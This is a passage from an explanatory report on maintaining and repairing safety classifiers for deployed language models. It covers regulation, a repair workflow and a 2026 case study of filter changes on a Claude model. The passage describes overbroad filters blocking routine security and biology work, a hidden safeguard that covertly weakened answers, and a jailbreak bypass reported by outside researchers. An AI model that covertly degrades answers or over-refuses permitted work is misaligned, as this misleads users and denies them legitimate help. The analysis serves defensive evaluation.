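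The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system, such as one that selects job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. Providers must also monitor how their systems perform after release. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. A general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system under the Act, so the timing makes little difference to its filter.

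The Act's rules for general-purpose models matter more for such filters. Since August 2025, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have had to assess and mitigate that risk. The Act doesn't specify how often to test a filter, but a developer that relies on one to control a systemic risk could be in breach if it lets the filter become less effective.

These developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the code as voluntary in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Signatories accept that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously, including after release. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework that links to the code and has sections on updating the report for each model, events that trigger a reassessment of the framework,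 and readiness for serious incidents.

The US bank guidance, which took effect in April 2026 and replaced rules from 2011, isn't enforceable. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It covers other AI models, so it may apply to a small classifier in a bank's chatbot, but it doesn't apply to a generative model that does the same job. US regulators also planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

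In version 3.4 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. If its practices depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, the company will track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report, three to six months later. It will also try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report.

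This gives Anthropic a fixed minimum, which helps guard against gradual decline. But the policy covers overall risk and sets no pass marks for individual updates. A weakened filter could also run for months before the next report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy provides for a yearly outside check on whether the company followed its main procedures, though that check doesn't assess the results.

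| Rule | Legal force | Effect on a language-model filter |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Statute in force, guidance non-binding | Applies only within a medical device, otherwise a comparison |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding once the duties apply | Applies only if the filter is part of a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding since August 2025 | Applies indirectly, through the duty to mitigate risk |
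| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Guides signatories |
| US bank guidance | Not enforceable | Mostly a comparison |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Guides Anthropic's own filters |

### Speed and scrutiny

How much testing is worthwhile depends on whether the change makes the filter stricter or more lenient. In the shadow-run example, the candidate catches 18 more attacks a day, so delaying it by a week lets through 126 more attacks. If one missed attack is as bad as 1,300 false flags, as in the earlier calculation, the delay does as much harm as 164,000 false flags. A rushed candidate with a false positive rate of 1% would add 9,000 false flags a day. It would have to run for 18 days to do as much harm as the delay, but the rollback rule would stop it on the first day.

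For a change that lets more through, by contrast, skipping the tests is riskier than waiting for them. Suppose a new version would spare users 500 false flags a day. Waiting a week for tests would mean 3,500 more false flags, which do about as much harm as three missed attacks. If the developer skips the tests and the new version misses 20 more attacks a day, it does more harm than that in its first day, and it may be weeks before anyone notices.

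A developer should therefore release stricter changes quickly and test them while they run, but complete all the tests before relaxing a filter. Retraining usually makes a filter stricter in some ways and more relaxed in others, but a developer can safely treat it as a stricter change for a while by running the old and new filters together. The argument for speed also depends on how harmful the missed attacks are. For a filter against mild insults, a missed attack might be only as bad as ten false flags. The week's delay would then do as much harm as 1,260 false flags, which is less than the harm from a single day with the faulty candidate.

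### A combined workflow

The following workflow combines the practices described above with deadlines chosen for the example service. No regulator or company has adopted it in this form. One person may fill several roles, but the builder can't be the tester or the approver.

| Step | Responsible | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the bypass and rate its severity | Incident lead | 1 day | Working examples, severity scores and likely cause |
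| 2. Stop the technique temporarily | Engineer on duty | Set by the severity level | The change, the expected false flags and a review date |
| 3. Build the candidate | Builder | 7 days | Training data, versions and threshold |
| 4. Test it on stored prompts | Tester | 2 days | Results by technique and type of traffic, with all failed candidates |
| 5. Run it in the shadow of the current filter | Tester | 7 days | Disagreements and the reviewers' labels |
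| 6. Approve or reject it | Approver | 1 day | The evidence file, the decision and any objections |
| 7. Release it in stages | Engineer on duty | 4 days | Flags, missing scores and any rollback |
| 8. Remove the temporary measure and review the case | Approver | 7 days after full release | Replay results, new complaints and the next assessment date |

Changes within an authorised plan do not need the sixth step, because the approver has already set the pass marks. They also do not need the shadow run if the old filter keeps running beside the new one. Every three months, the approver reviews all these changes together and compares the current filter with the last fully approved version.

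In an emergency, the engineer on duty and the incident lead can jointly release a change that only adds blocks, right after the tests on stored prompts. The approver then has seven days to review it. If the engineer and the incident lead disagree about whether to act, the technique stays blocked until the approver decides.

If every deadline is met, the permanent repair reaches all users 22 days after the report, within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow. If the candidate fails in the fourth or fifth step, a second attempt will probably miss the one-month limit, so the incident lead should tell the approver at once. The approver then decides whether the temporary measure is strong enough to last or the developer must restrict access to the model.

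## How the Claude Fable 5 filters were changed in 2026

Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 three times between June and August 2026. It made a hidden safeguard visible, tightened the cybersecurity filter after a reported bypass, and relaxed the biology filter. Anthropic's posts and press coverage make this the best-documented public case of a developer repairing filters on a model already in use.

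| | Hidden safeguard, 10 June | Cybersecurity filter, 30 June | Biology filter, 7 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Public criticism | Amazon's report, then a government order | False positives that Anthropic had expected |
| Diagnosis | Users couldn't tell when the safeguard acted | Disputed between Anthropic and the government | The rules were too broad |
| Repair | A visible switch to a weaker model | A retrained classifier | New rules, new training data and retraining |
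| Test result announced | None | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Approver | Nobody named | The Commerce Department, which lifted its controls | Nobody named |

### A cautious launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. The filters had a wide safety margin because Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. Anthropic later explained that more precise biology filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

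The tests before launch concentrated on missed attacks. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner made single requests for help with cyberattacks and got none, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic wrote at launch that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks completely and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

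The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also counts sessions instead of requests. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of requests, a false flag will appear in about 5% of sessions with 10 requests and 39% of sessions with 100. The average can also hide a much higher rate in one group. If security work made up 2% of sessions and every one of them triggered a fallback, the overall figure could still be under 5%.

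Many users complained that the filters were too broad. A security practitioner told SecurityBrief that terms central to routine defensive work, such as CVEs (catalogue entries for known software flaws), frequently triggered the fallback. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The founder of a routing company later told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

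### Making a hidden safeguard visible

One safeguard operated without notice to users. According to Goldman, Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected within hours of the launch. Some thought Anthropic shouldn't restrict this work at all, but much of the anger was about secrecy, because a user couldn't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best attempt.

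Anthropic apologised on 10 June and promised to make the safeguard visible that week. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. In a statement to Goldman, the company also warned that "users may experience more false positives" while it refined the classifiers.

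*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. According to Anthropic, a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives. This makes sense because an attacker who sees a fallback notice knows immediately that a prompt has failed, and can reword it until the notice stops appearing. To withstand that, a classifier has to catch many similar wordings, including some that harmless users type.

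The first repair therefore changed the filter's action, and the extra false positives would come from adjusting the classifier to cope with that change. Anthropic announced no test results for either change.

Visible safeguards also help the developer, because users who see a notice can send feedback, which Anthropic uses to narrow its filters. Users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so nobody outside the company could check that the hidden safeguard made few mistakes.

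Anthropic has also made some probing more expensive by charging for certain requests that its filters block before the model has written anything. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge applies to the biology, distillation and AI development filters, which had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't apply to the cybersecurity filter, so that filter's false positive rate was presumably still higher.

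### The bypass and the suspension

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within about two days of its release and told Anthropic (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

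Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the decision but accepts the order. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

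Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed no unique capability. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not got beyond the safety margin. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

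Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the administration believed the workaround opened up the full cyberattack abilities of the more advanced model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the problem as an isolated case.

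Anthropic seems to have focused on what the technique had produced so far, and the government on what the model behind the filter could do. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. If so, showing that weaker models could match the outputs in the report wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about those outputs but weaker evidence about the technique, because its posts report no tests of the technique on vulnerabilities that other models can't find. On the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic drafted afterwards, the technique would be rated CJS-0 if it doesn't work on those vulnerabilities, but might need an urgent response if it does.

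The government published even less to support its position. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specifics. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official later told Congress that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about how good a filter has to be. Herrera and Nolan wrote that officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, though many security experts say every current model can be jailbroken in some way. No test of limited size could have shown that a filter met this standard. Anthropic argued that requiring every company to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

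### The replacement classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier while the model was offline. By 30 June, it had reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic wrote that in the remaining cases the model might provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure shows that the repair worked on the attack that prompted it, but Anthropic's post gives no results on modified versions of that attack. Modified attacks may well succeed more often, as they did when Peng and colleagues tested rapid response. Anthropic also didn't publish the number of attempts, how much they differed from one another, or the new classifier's false negative rate on other attacks.

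The main outside evidence comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. They agreed that the safeguards were, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". Because this verdict covers both versions, we can't tell from it how much the new classifier improved on the old one. It does suggest that the government's testers thought fairly highly of the filter that led to the suspension.

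Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no rate. These flags are false positives under the company's own rules, which list debugging and secure coding as benign uses that the filter isn't meant to block. If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the fix made the filter worse for programmers and prevented very little harm. It may still have been worthwhile, since it got the model back into use.

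The suspension also made the new classifier harder to test. Nobody was using Fable 5, so Anthropic couldn't run the new classifier in shadow mode alongside the old filter on live traffic. It could have used stored requests from the first four days or traffic to other models, but it hasn't described doing either.

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June, it allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but is available only to organisations that the government and Anthropic trust. On 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models after evaluating the models' current "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

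In effect, the Commerce Department approved the changed filter. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in his letter, reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments include working with the government on protocols for future models and reporting malicious activity. This resembles a rollback rule, but with no stated limit for triggering it. The public announcements also didn't include a pass mark for the classifier, so another developer couldn't use this case to work out how good its own repair would have to be.

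Anthropic also promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing after significant jailbreaks, and began setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### Relaxing the biology filter

The August change wasn't a response to drift. The biology filter had been working as its rules required, but the rules covered almost everything. Anthropic had chosen such broad rules because its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give someone trying to cause biological harm abilities they couldn't find elsewhere.

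Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to include detailed exemptions and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them. It then built new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. Users can now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to a weaker model.

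In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. That figure doesn't show whether the filter misses more attacks. Suppose the old filter produced 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them for requests it should block, and the new filter produces 150 on the same traffic, an 85% reduction. The new filter may have kept all 100 correct blocks and cut false positives from 900 to 50, or it may have kept only 80 correct blocks, with 70 false positives, and missed 20 requests that the old filter caught.

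Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 85% differently, as the reduction in how often the filter fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If all 900 false positives in the example were of that kind, an 85% cut would leave 135. Adding the 100 correct blocks gives 235 fallbacks, a total reduction of about 77%. Both descriptions could be accurate if nearly all the original fallbacks were for harmless elementary questions, which is plausible for a filter that blocked almost all of biology.

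The August post gives no false negative rate for either the old or the new classifier. This omission matters more than it did in June because the August change relaxed the filter. Each exemption also gives attackers another kind of permitted request to imitate. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so the most informative test would have used harmful requests written to resemble the newly permitted ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a minimum standard of robustness for its biological weapons classifiers, but the post includes no results that would let outsiders check whether the new version meets it.

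Outsiders have less evidence about the riskier change, which made the biology filter more permissive. Government researchers tested the stricter cybersecurity filter, and a government department decided when the model could return. For the biology filter, Anthropic says that outside experts commented on the rules, but it names no outside tester or approver. Anthropic may well have tested the classifier thoroughly in private, and several weeks is a reasonable time for that work.

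Anthropic updated the biology filters in its own apps and platform on 6 August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so for a time the same model had different filters depending on where it was used. By then, flagged biology requests were also going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A stronger fallback model gives more help to users whose requests were wrongly flagged, but also to those whose requests were rightly flagged. Upgrading it changes what happens to flagged requests, so the developer should test the filter again.

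### Further changes in September

Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity filter when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. The rest came from a more accurate classifier, and Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributed.

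The size of the reduction also depends on the starting point. If the filter caused 100 interventions at launch and the July classifier raised that to 150, a 60% reduction from July would leave 60, which is only 40% below the launch level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model confirms that its filter causes fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but gives no figure in its summary. It adds that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, and that the filter is still more likely to trigger than the one on Opus 5.

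Every Fable 5.1 user can now use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, less than three months after Amazon's report that Fable 5 had identified vulnerabilities led to that model's suspension. A developer that loosens its policy in this way has to relabel its replay set, because some requests that the classifier was right to block in July count as false positives if it blocks them in September. It should still block requests for a working exploit.
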